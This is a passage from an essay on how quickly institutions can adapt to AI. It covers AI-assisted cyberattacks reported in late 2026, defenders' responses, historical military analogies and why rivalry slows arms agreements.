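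AI could also help institutions keep up, for example by summarising trial data overnight or drafting a regulation in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this to help significantly, but they think human thinking and official schedules would still limit the pace. If the FDA finished its analysis in a day, it would still have to give 15 days' notice of its meeting. They therefore want governments to remove unnecessary obstacles to using AI and to start designing new institutions before the acceleration begins. This seems sensible even if the acceleration never comes, provided that governments distinguish pointless delays from those that give outsiders time to find mistakes.

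### Technologies that need few users

Evidence that technologies spread slowly is reassuring mainly about those whose effects depend on how many people use them. Others, such as nuclear weapons, can have large effects with only one user.

Cyberattacks are a current example. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator heard of 830 breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these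 breaches, but it is hard to say how many.

Most businesses have yet to adopt AI, but a small number of users can still have a large effect because their victims don't have to adopt anything. Suppose 100 criminal groups can each attack ten companies a month. If AI lets each group attack 100, the total rises from 1,000 attacks a month to 10,000 with the same number of groups. New York's safety rules for large developers would not directly stop someone abroad who has downloaded an open model.

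Defenders can adapt as well. The British agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI can also help programmers find weaknesses before attackers do, and a software company can send one fix to millions of customers. These are strong reasons to doubt that attackers will keep a large advantage.

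But good security practice has to spread too. If known precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, many organisations had not yet taken them. Every organisation has to protect itself, and an attacker can search for those that haven't. The slow spread of security practice therefore makes the technology more dangerous, although slow diffusion makes most products less so.

Rivalry can shorten these delays, because armed forces that fail to adapt often decline quickly, as Krepinevich notes. By 1442, about 20 years after guns began to decide sieges, the French government was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on older kinds of equipment. Defenders also adapted, by fighting in the open once castles could no longer protect them.

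The same pressure probably does less to speed up rules that rivals have to agree on. A government that fears falling behind has a strong reason to adopt a new weapon quickly, but also a reason to put off any agreement that would limit the weapon. Even where rivalry speeds up adjustment, the adjustment may still be too slow. The shift to nuclear weapons and missiles took about fifteen years, longer than the decade in which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress.
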